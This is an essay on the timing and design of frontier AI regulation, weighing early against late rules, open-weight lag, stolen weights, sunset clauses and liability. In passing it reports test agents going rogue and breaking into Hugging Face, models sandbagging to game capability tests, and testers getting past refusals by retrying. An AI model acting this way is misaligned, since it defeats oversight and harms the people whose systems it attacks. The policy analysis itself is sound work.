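If a late rule works only with probability q, the left side of the break-even condition gains the term p·e·(1 − q)·H₂. The chance that a rule is well aimed therefore has to be estimated separately for the early rule (e) and the late one (q).

In the first example, with a harm of 1,000 and a 20% chance of repeal, waiting was better, 41 to 15. If the later harm is also 1,000, the left side increases by 0.1 × 0.5 × (1 − q) × 1,000, or 50 × (1 − q). The table leaves out backlash.

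| Chance that the late rule is adequate (q) | Left side | Right side | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 | 41 | Wait |
| 80% | 25 | 41 | Wait |
| 50% | 40 | 41 | Wait, barely |
| 30% | 50 | 41 | Act |

Acting early is better than waiting if the later rule has less than a 48% chance of being well aimed, which is close to the early rule's 50% chance. Suppose lawmakers would get the rule right 80% of the time after calm study and 30% of the time in a crisis. Waiting is then better only if the chance that they write the later rule in a crisis is below 64%.

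A false alarm could also push lawmakers who had waited into passing a needless law. If there is a 20% chance of such a panic when the danger is unreal, the expected loss from waiting rises by 0.9 × 0.2 × 50 = 9, and acting becomes better once q falls below 66%. The concern that an early law would be permanent applies here too, since a law passed in a panic may be just as hard to repeal.

A crisis could instead make q higher than e. An accident shows lawmakers at least one way that AI does serious harm, which is more than they know beforehand. But they may then write rules for that kind of accident and neglect other dangers. After a cyberattack by AI agents, for example, Congress might pass strict rules on computer security and do nothing about biological weapons.

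The quality of a crisis law also depends on the proposals available when the crisis comes. The AI incidents of 2026 had not produced a comprehensive federal law by early December, but a worse incident might. Congress would then probably turn to the state laws, the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft, just as it turned to Kefauver's bill in 1962. The state laws and Anthropic's draft rely on compute thresholds, and unless somebody works out a better measure, a late law could repeat the mistake of an early one. Hearings, careful drafting and government staff who can test models would make a good law more likely, but they take years and have to begin before the crisis.

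## What cannot be undone if dangerous AI spreads first

A legislature that waits for a disaster before regulating AI assumes it can still control the technology afterwards. That depends on how far the technology has spread by then, and in what form. A developer may have published a model's weights (its trained parameters), or a thief may have copied them. Rival developers may have learned the methods behind a dangerous capability. Businesses may rely on a system that turns out to be harmful.

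### Published weights

Nobody can take back a model's weights once a developer has published them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a company that keeps its model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model. After publication, anyone can strip out the safeguards, pass on copies and run the model in private. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro on hacking exercises, the model occasionally refused, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

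A government could still order websites to remove the files and cloud companies to stop running the model. This would keep it from most businesses, including those with harmless uses, but a criminal who already had a copy could keep using it. The price of computing wouldn't stop many criminals either. In AISI's tests, one long attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that got about as far.

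A published model may become less dangerous as people learn to defend against it, and the model itself can help them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

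A security fix can even help attackers until it reaches users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a research group's running list of findings, includes a case from October 2026 in which the newer GLM-5.3 turned security fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had made the fixes public but not yet sent them to users. Still, a browser update reaches most users within days or weeks, while defending people against a new pathogen would take much longer.

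### How long open-weight models take to catch up

The delay between a closed model and an open-weight one of similar ability gives defenders and lawmakers time to prepare. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of this delay, based on when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

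Other general estimates are close to this. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculated about 4.4 months from the length of tasks models can complete. The lag in hacking ability seems to be longer. AISI measured four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured six to seven in October.

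*How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Some developers may have trained their models on the public questions, which would make those models look better than they are.

| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |
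| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

A reasonable estimate of the lag behind closed models in late 2026 is three to five months for general ability and four to seven for hacking, though it could be longer on work unlike the public tests. The lag starts at a closed model's public release. The developer usually has the model earlier, so lawmakers would gain time if companies had to tell them about dangerous capabilities before release.

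### Stolen weights

A closed model can spread without its developer's consent if someone steals it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Meta got some of the copies removed but could not recover the rest.

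A thief who keeps the weights secret may be easier to contain than one who posts them. The police might seize the computers, or a government might threaten sanctions against the country responsible, but nobody could prove that the thief had destroyed every copy. The thief would also need expensive hardware to run a frontier model, but that obstacle does not last long. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

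Model theft is easiest to deal with before it happens. Anthropic and OpenAI said in December 2026 that they had tightened security around their most capable models. A company can do this without a law, but it bears only part of the harm if a thief succeeds, so it may spend too little on security.

### Methods that others learn

A rival doesn't need a model's weights if it can work out how to train a similar one. OpenAI did not publish the training method for o1, its first reasoning model. DeepSeek later published R1 with a paper on how it had trained the model. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind o1.

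Developers now guard their methods closely, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge the danger. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, examines how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it "could accelerate other AI developers". This secrecy also keeps lawmakers from seeing evidence they may be waiting for.

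Once researchers know a method, nobody can make them forget it, so governments can only restrict what people need to use it, such as advanced chips, or protect what it threatens. The second approach is under way in cryptography. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. But other researchers now know there is something to find, and the companies point out that "American labs are not the only research labs".

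The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so no software update can remove them. Organizations have to switch to newer algorithms that rest on different principles. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to finish switching several years from now and will instead finish in the first half of 2027. Many others have old equipment and fewer engineers, so the switch will take them longer. The companies have not said whether the weaknesses affect encryption. If they do, switching will not protect messages that a spy has already recorded and can decrypt later.

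### Dependence on systems in use

People can reverse their dependence on an AI system, but doing so gets harder the longer they rely on it. Federal officials had Fable 5 taken offline in June 2026, three days after its release, so few customers could have reorganized their work around it. After three years, a hospital might have rebuilt its records system around such a model and let go of the staff who used to do the work. Officials could still shut the model down, but patients would suffer while the hospital hired and trained replacements.

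Investors also come to depend on a system. Hashim and colleagues report that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, so another shutdown would now cost many shareholders money and give them a reason to oppose it. A government can reduce the disruption to customers by setting a deadline months ahead. That works for a gradual harm such as biased decisions, but not for a model that is helping attackers today.

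Using this power may drive customers towards open-weight models, which it cannot reach. AISI notes that one advantage of these models is that their developers cannot change or discontinue them once they are in use. A business that lost access to Fable 5 has a reason to choose an open-weight model next time. Each recall of a closed model could therefore make more of the economy dependent on models that cannot be withdrawn.

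### Ball's three conditions

Dean Ball's case for waiting, in his 2024 essay for Hyperdimensional, depends on how unlikely it is that three things will happen together:

1. Models jump from doing little harm to being able to cause a catastrophe, which he put at roughly $500 million in damage, as SB 1047 did.
2. Nobody keeps those models under control.
3. Policymakers stay indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

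Ball found the jump in capability the most believable of the three. He described four ways in which control might fail: the most advanced model might be open-weight from the start, a company might control its closed model poorly, open-weight developers might quickly copy a dangerous closed model, or a hostile group might build one itself. He thought the first three unlikely, because companies monitor their users and because firms such as Meta and Mistral have investors and a reputation to protect. He conceded that a hostile state could build a dangerous model, but said a lawsuit from California's attorney general would not deter it. He doubted that American governments would be indifferent, because he had never seen them "more primed to regulate anything".

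His argument gets its strength from requiring all three conditions. If each had an independent 30% chance, the chance of all three would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. But the conditions are related, since very rapid progress makes a jump more likely and leaves companies and officials less time to respond. If the first condition still had a 30% chance but made each of the others 60% likely, the chance of all three would be 10.8%, four times as high.

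Two of the conditions are also stricter than they need to be. Waiting fails whenever a danger spreads faster than governments can respond, which can happen without a jump or indifference. Suppose a new closed model gives serious help to attackers, and an open-weight model matches it five months later. Officials take two months to understand the problem, and the legislature takes another twelve to pass a law and bring it into force. The law takes effect nine months too late, even though everyone took the danger seriously.

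Most of the disasters people fear seem to require some loss of control, but that loss need not last. A company could lose control of a model for a day and regain it after a thief has copied the weights.

### Whether capability jumped in 2026

AI progress in 2026 was very fast but mostly continuous. METR measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November report (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on mainly software tasks. It had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours. Hacking ability has grown more slowly, doubling every 5.7 months since 2024 according to an earlier study reported by The Decoder.

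Growth at these rates leaves little more time than a jump would. The upper end of Ball's range is 18 months. In that time, the tasks become 32 times longer if their length doubles every 3.6 months, and about nine times longer if it doubles every 5.7 months. The pace may also be rising. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

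A model that can complete longer tasks is not necessarily more dangerous. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model might excel at work that a computer can check, such as code, and still lack the judgement to carry out a complicated attack without help.

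Some dangerous abilities did improve abruptly. In April 2026, AISI saw two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, make some of the largest advances in hacking since it began testing in 2023. Progress in cryptography also looks abrupt from outside the companies. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. A little over four months later, the companies announced weaknesses in cryptography that does protect the internet. Because they are keeping the dates of discovery secret, outsiders cannot tell how sudden the change was.

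None of this meets Ball's condition as he worded it. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads the December statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent. The companies also found the weaknesses before release, which gave defenders a head start. Ball had hoped for this kind of early evidence, but it would have been much less useful if the first model to find the weaknesses had been open-weight.

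### Whether anyone lost control

OpenAI lost control of a closed model in July 2026, when hundreds of its test agents went rogue, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). These agents broke into Hugging Face. Ball had reasoned in 2024 that companies would catch misuse by monitoring their customers, but this incident began during an internal test, with no hostile customer involved. OpenAI later reported that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

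The break-in was not a catastrophe, and there is no sign that OpenAI lost the model itself. It is better evidence about how well companies contain their systems than about how much damage those systems can do. OpenAI has since been more cautious. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that when the company found its Astra model had reached its "critical" level for hacking, it planned to limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

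Ball was right that the leading models would not start out open-weight, but less accurate about how soon open-weight developers would follow. He had Meta and Mistral in mind, but by 2026 the closest followers were Chinese companies, which American investors and public opinion influence less. These companies now publish models within months of the equivalent closed ones. It remains uncertain whether they will publish one that can cause a catastrophe. AISI doubts that it can use its figures to predict how soon open-weight models will match the advances of April 2026.

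### Whether governments stayed indifferent

Governments responded to the danger. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that in June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned leaders to prepare for AI-driven cyberattacks, saying "The timeline is not years, it is months". The same month, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a testing programme for frontier models, and officials made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5. On 2 December, after the discoveries in cryptography, the National Security Agency called for an immediate start on switching algorithms.

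By then three states had frontier laws and the EU could enforce its rules for general-purpose models, but Congress had passed no comprehensive law. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which would add recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk, was still a bill. After the summer's containment failures, Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI said that companies' voluntary reports had "proven insufficient". She called for compulsory reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents and a government response plan ready before the next one.

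Officials acted fastest on closed models and did least about open-weight models, even though they could withdraw only the closed ones. The White House's voluntary framework has so far left out open models, according to The Next Web. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. That may have been the right decision, since a ban would have deprived the public of many useful models. But governments can pay attention and still fail to prevent an irreversible release, so Ball's worst case does not require them to be indifferent.

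At the start of December, less than five months had passed since the attack on Hugging Face, so Congress might still respond within the 6 to 18 months Ball allowed. By December, open-weight models were about as good as the closed models of early September.

### What Ball says now

Ball's main worry in 2026 was how the government had acted. In his essay *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 26 June 2026), he argued that the executive order's supposedly voluntary testing had become "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". His examples were the withdrawal of Fable and the government's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies.

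This supports Ball's earlier prediction that officials would react strongly once they felt threatened. It also shows a drawback of relying on that reaction, because the licensing he objected to arrived without the evidence-based law he had hoped waiting would produce. Ball also had a personal stake, since one of his two examples was a model from OpenAI, which had hired him a week earlier (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*).

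In October, as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, he gave a lecture at Harvard about a longer-term danger. He urged his audience to reject what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will inevitably replace humans as the driving force of society. He said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. The Harvard Crimson did not report that he withdrew his 2024 argument, but a gradual handover of companies and government to AI would be harmful even without a sudden jump, and dependence would make it hard to reverse.

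### What delay costs

A needless rule that slows down medicine can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to the danger of superintelligence, makes the strongest version of this point in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation, when refusing it is also dangerous.

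His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that medicine developed by superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence at once has a probability x of killing everybody, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

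The choice in that model is between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom allows for a delay during which safety research lowers the risk, waiting is often better. The best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. If the initial risk is low, the best delay is often zero. In many cases he would develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

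Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for speeding up AI, a position Häggström finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A more specific objection is that Bostrom counts only people alive today. Human extinction would also prevent every future generation from living, and Bostrom acknowledges that even a very long delay could be justified if those generations are counted. In a preface to the online version, he writes that the best timing all things considered depends on factors he left out.

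Roughly 170,000 people die each day, or about 5.1 million a month, which is 0.06% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would end nearly all deaths, delaying it by a month would save more of the people alive today than would die because of the wait if the delay lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points. Most proposed AI laws would delay much less than that. If a rule delayed for a month medical advances that would prevent 1% of deaths, about 51,000 people would die as a result. To make up for those deaths, a rule meant to prevent an attack that would kill 10 million people would have to lower the chance of that attack by at least half a percentage point.

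Deaths during a delay are as permanent as deaths in a catastrophe. But a government that realizes the delay was a mistake can end it and stop further losses, whereas nobody would be left to correct a mistake that caused extinction. Smaller catastrophes, however terrible, are not irreversible in that sense. A country can recover from a cyberattack that costs $1 billion, and its legislature can learn from it.

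### A badly aimed rule prevents nothing

Under the break-even condition, a possible catastrophe, however large, justifies a rule only if the rule makes the catastrophe less likely. If the rule in the last example had no effect on the attack, 51,000 people would die from the delay with no benefit. If the rule had a 50% chance of working, it would have to lower the risk by one percentage point when it worked, instead of half a point, to justify the delay.

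Some current proposals are open to this objection. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether a ban on recursive self-improvement would apply to a developer who uses a coding agent to improve a training program, or who lets an agent run experiments and choose the best results. Lorica isn't sure what such a ban would prohibit without a definition that officials can enforce. The same doubt applies to the part of Amodei's plan that would limit self-improvement.

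Lawmakers can more easily target the irreversible step itself, when a model's weights are published or stolen. A law could require developers to test a model before publishing its weights, or to protect the weights of their strongest models against theft. Lawmakers would not need to predict which training method will produce the next dangerous model, because publication and theft change little as the technology develops. If a test turned out to be unnecessary, the developer could still publish the model a few weeks late.

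Testing models before publication would prevent little if only some of the developers who publish them had to do it. An American law could make Amazon test a model like Ergo before release, but it would not directly bind the Chinese developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months closer to the frontier than Ergo.

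## Rules designed to be changed

A legislature that fears getting stuck with a bad AI law can write one that is easy to drop or correct. Lawmakers have several ways to do this, and each changes a different part of the break-even condition. In that condition, r is the chance that they drop a needless rule, e is the chance that an early rule is well aimed, and c and C are the rule's costs in the first period and afterwards.

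| Device | What it changes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Raises r | Lawmakers renew the rule out of habit, or let a needed one lapse |
| Sunrise clause, which delays a rule until set conditions are met | Lowers c | The conditions take too long, and nobody has protection in the meantime |
| Mandatory review | Raises r, and e over time | Nobody has to act on the findings |
| Definition that an agency can update | Raises e over time | The agency does nothing, or can't change the part that is wrong |
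| Conditional rule, which applies only once a capability appears | Lowers c and C if the danger is unreal | The test misses the capability, or a company games it |

### Sunset clauses

A law with a sunset clause expires unless the legislature renews it, instead of staying in force by default. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) distinguishes these clauses from general sunset laws, which require a legislature to review whole agencies or programs regularly. In Texas, for example, a Sunset Advisory Commission studies state agencies on a rotating schedule.

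In the earlier example with a harm of 1,000, acting was better than waiting only if lawmakers were at least 78% likely to drop a needless rule. A sunset clause would therefore make acting better only if lawmakers let nearly four in five needless rules lapse. If they renewed half of them out of habit, the left side of the condition would be 15 and the right side 27.5, so waiting would still be better.

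American states have tested sunset laws since Colorado passed one of the first in 1976. According to Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, the first round of reviews commonly eliminated agencies of little value, but the remaining agencies learned how to pass a review, and later rounds became routine. By the 1990s, several states had repealed their sunset laws or replaced them with less strict audits.

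The same article summarizes a study by Jones and Quandt (2025) that linked sunset laws to a 27% rise in a state's economic output per person within ten years. So large an effect is hard to believe, since these laws mostly make legislators review agencies. The estimate shrank when the researchers left out states without a good match for comparison, and some groups of states showed no gain or even a loss. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* covers all fifty states and finds, more modestly, that sunset provisions reduced the amount of regulation more than other kinds of review did. But neither study shows whether legislators dropped the needless rules and kept the useful ones. Legislators may have had other aims, since Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, call these laws a key tool for a legislature asserting itself against the executive.

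Congress has often turned temporary measures into lasting ones, as it did with the ban on internet access taxes. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) examines the laws that followed the attacks of September 2001, when Congress was also responding to a newly recognized danger. The Patriot Act set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the other two until 2020, when it let them lapse. One renewal did involve a real review, because new information had come out before the deadline. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using one of the powers to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress ended the practice when that power came up for renewal in 2015. A sunset clause in an AI law would probably work better if the law also required companies to report incidents, so that Congress had new information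 before the deadline.

A sunset clause can also end a rule that people need. The federal ban on assault weapons expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it, while researchers still disagreed about whether it had worked. But a lapse mostly puts a legislature back where it would have been if it had waited. Renewing a law takes about as many votes as passing one, so lawmakers who can't renew an AI law would probably have struggled to pass one later. When the danger is real, a temporary law is riskier than a permanent one but not much riskier than having no law.

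*An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) cites earlier research suggesting that laws with sunset clauses are more likely to pass. If so, a sunset clause could also help a badly aimed law pass, which advocates of waiting may dislike.

### Sunrise clauses

Dickinson and Frazier would also delay a law until the government can enforce it. They argue that making developers file safety documents produces "theater, not safety" if the agency has no experts who can judge them.

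The EU came close to adopting a sunrise clause for its high-risk AI rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that the rules begin only after it had confirmed that companies had technical standards or guidelines to follow. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, companies would then have had six months to comply for uses such as hiring, and twelve for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Without that confirmation, the rules would still have begun on 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second.

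There was a good reason for the condition. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, states that late standards and late national authorities made the burden on companies heavier than legislators had expected. But companies could not have planned for an unknown starting date. The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* reports that two committees voted 101 to 9 for fixed dates, to give companies "predictability and legal certainty". National governments agreed, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*.

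The fixed dates are the latest start dates the Commission had proposed, so companies get the full delay even if the standards are ready early. If the standards are late again, the rules will take effect without them unless legislators grant another postponement.

A sunrise clause also gives power to whoever controls the condition. If a law takes effect only when an agency has enough experts, a governor who dislikes the law can leave the posts empty. And the law prevents no harm until it takes effect. Its advantage over waiting is that lawmakers have already passed it, which could save a year or more once the danger becomes clear.

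### Reviews and definitions that officials can update

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advised lawmakers to plan for changes to their thresholds, including replacing the metric if necessary. California's SB 53 follows this advice only in part. According to the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" each year, but the legislature can ignore its recommendations.

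Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fell below the law's compute threshold, which is an obvious problem for the first review to address. But the law's criteria for a better definition are hard to satisfy together. A developer should be able to tell before training whether the law will cover it, and outsiders should be able to check. A capability test fails the first criterion because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's disclosure of its training compute, so that measure fails the second. Basing the definition on a company's research spending would do better on both, because the company knows its budget and auditors can examine it.

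An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that legislators replaced this power with the annual report to address opponents' concerns. They did leave the incident reporting rules easy to adjust. The state's Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of California's if the federal rule is about as strict or stricter, and must withdraw that permission if the rule no longer meets that standard.

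The vetoed SB 1047 would have required an agency to update the definition of a "covered model" every year from 2027. But *Radical Optionality* points out that the bill's $100 million training-cost threshold, which the agency could not have changed, would have gone out of date much sooner. In January 2025, a few months after the veto, DeepSeek released its R1 model. The final training run for the model it was built on had cost less than $6 million. Legislators had probably added the cost threshold to reassure start-ups, which would have been less reassured by a threshold that an agency could alter. The concessions that help a bill pass may therefore also make it harder to update.

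The European Commission has more power than California's officials. The current text of *Article 51* of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. The Commission can also add tests of capability. Under Article 97 of the *EU AI Act*, this power lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless the European Parliament or national governments object, whereas a sunset clause would end it unless lawmakers acted to renew it.

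The threshold was still 10^25 operations in July 2026, nearly two years after the act came into force. The Commission may have thought the number was still right, particularly as it can add individual models that fall below the threshold. But the Commission can't change the act's basic decision to regulate models instead of companies. *Radical Optionality* notes that this decision has already caused confusion over when a modified model counts as a new one.

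Giving an agency this power also has risks. The agency can loosen a threshold as well as tighten it, after lobbying that attracts less attention than a vote in a legislature. In the United States, the Supreme Court has limited how much rule-making power Congress can give agencies.

### Rules that wait for a capability

A conditional, or "if-then", rule is a law that legislators pass now but that takes effect only if a specified event occurs. For example, a developer might have to secure a model against theft only once tests show that the model can carry out serious cyberattacks. If that never happens, the rule imposes almost no burden, so it matters little whether anyone repeals it.

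Leicht thinks this idea "looks elegant on a whiteboard" but works badly in practice. One of his objections is that nobody can yet measure capabilities well enough. If the law lets an expert panel decide when the rule applies, companies can't predict the decision. If it names specific tests, companies can game them, for instance by training a model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

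The break-even condition shows how accurate the tests would have to be. In the first example, waiting was better than an ordinary early rule by 41 to 15. The table shows the results if the same rule applies only when a test finds the danger. It assumes that the test misses a real danger as often as it raises a false alarm, and that lawmakers still repeal only 20% of needless rules that take effect.

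| How often the test is wrong | Left side | Right side | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 15 | 0.5 | Act |
| 20% of the time | 12 | 8.5 | Act |
| 30% of the time | 10.5 | 12.5 | Wait |

The tests don't have to be perfect, but gaming could easily make them too unreliable. Having outsiders run them would make gaming harder. Lawmakers could also apply the rule as soon as a developer can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, the standard Anthropic used when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. This would catch more real dangers but cause more false alarms.

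Leicht's other objection is political. Voters are worried about AI now, and a politician who passes a conditional rule can't show them any results for years, if ever. Leicht accepts that such rules can work on subjects that get little public attention, but AI is no longer one of them.

SB 53 avoids part of this problem because some of its duties apply at once. It also contains a kind of conditional rule that the companies write themselves. In its safety framework, a large developer describes which capabilities it considers dangerous and how it will reduce the risk when a model reaches them, and the law requires the developer to follow that framework. This means the state doesn't have to choose the tests. But a developer can choose a lenient trigger, or change it later as long as the developer publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

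### Radical optionality

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI think governments should put off heavy regulation but prepare for it at almost any price. They call this strategy "radical optionality" in their April 2026 essay of that name, which starts from four assumptions:

1. AI may bring changes as large as the industrial revolution within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to manage them.
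3. A technology with such important military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
4. A government needs years to build the capacity to provide it.

They mainly propose ways to gather information. Developers would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive details to the federal government, and independent audits would follow. Employees who warned officials about a serious danger would have legal protection even if their company had broken no law. SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to manage such risks.

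Winter and Bullock expect the reporting to be a very small burden on companies. They write that a federal rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

They also want governments to hire far more experts, for instance through a reserve of private-sector specialists whom officials could call on in an emergency. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would get a permanent legal basis and more money, since its British counterpart has about ten times its funding. The government would set security standards to protect models from theft, and could require federal contractors to meet them. Congress would override state laws only after deciding what federal policy should replace them.

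The strategy is "radical" because of how much its supporters would spend. Winter and Bullock argue that even a 95% chance of wasting the money would be acceptable, given what is at stake. They would be much more careful about measures that slow innovation.

#### The objection that it gives government too much power

People who distrust regulators may worry that these preparations would give the government powers it will find excuses to use. Bullock (2026) concedes in a later article that he can't promise officials won't abuse new powers. He thinks companies might still prefer a competent government if the public suddenly demanded regulation. The essay relies on oversight by elected politicians and deliberately leaves out wider emergency powers. It gives the example of a contract dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign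 adversaries to punish an American company.

Events soon after the essay appeared support both sides. In June 2026, federal officials made Anthropic withdraw its newest models even though there was no law on such models, so weak formal powers had not stopped the government from acting forcefully. But the licensing system that Dean Ball complained about grew out of voluntary testing, and Winter and Bullock recommend more government testing.

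Expertise may also be hard to keep. One reader of Bullock's article replied that the Supreme Court had just ruled, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that the president can fire the leaders of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The reader thought this would make it very difficult to build an expert staff there.

#### The objection that it does too little

People who want strict rules now can object that information does not stop a dangerous release. In the break-even condition, these measures mainly raise q, the chance that a late rule is adequate, and help lawmakers pass it sooner. They do little about harm that occurs before that rule passes. Winter and Bullock answer that governments have been terrible at predicting technology, and that proposals for much stricter rules have no realistic chance of passing soon. They think supporters of those proposals should back theirs in the meantime.

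But the strategy leaves open when preparation should end. Governments are supposed to regulate once the need is clear, and Leicht doubts it will become clear in time. A conditional rule would set that point in advance, but only if someone can write a reliable test.

Leicht also thinks small requests are a bad political strategy. He doubts politicians will want to champion a cause whose advocates call AI the biggest danger in history and then ask only for disclosure. California and New York have passed disclosure laws, which is some evidence against him. According to Winter and Bullock, a bill in Congress to create a federal testing program never had a serious chance.

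### Leaving it to the courts

Dickinson and Frazier would rely mainly on courts instead of any of these devices. Judges already apply broad standards such as "reasonable care" to new machines, and can do the same with AI without defining a frontier model. If a self-driving system causes a crash, a court can ask whether the manufacturer designed it badly or the user was careless. When a victim can't show exactly what went wrong inside a complex system, a court can sometimes infer negligence from the accident itself.

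Lawsuits also uncover facts that legislators could not have foreseen. Dickinson and Frazier accept that courts are slow and sometimes inconsistent, but they prefer those problems to having to fix a mistake in a statute. A court's ruling can also be hard to reverse, though it usually affects fewer people than a badly written law.

Leicht expects liability to work less well when AI agents act on their own, because it is harder to say who was responsible. Suppose one company trains a model, another builds an agent on it, and a customer gives the agent a vague instruction that leads to a break-in. A court could spend years dividing the blame, and meanwhile other companies wouldn't know which of them had to take more care.

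The greater weakness is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion could cause $500 billion in damage, and a $100 million precaution would lower the chance of this by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution saves society $500 million on average, so it is worth buying. But it saves the developer at most $50 million, because bankruptcy limits its loss, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the developer too little reason to buy it.

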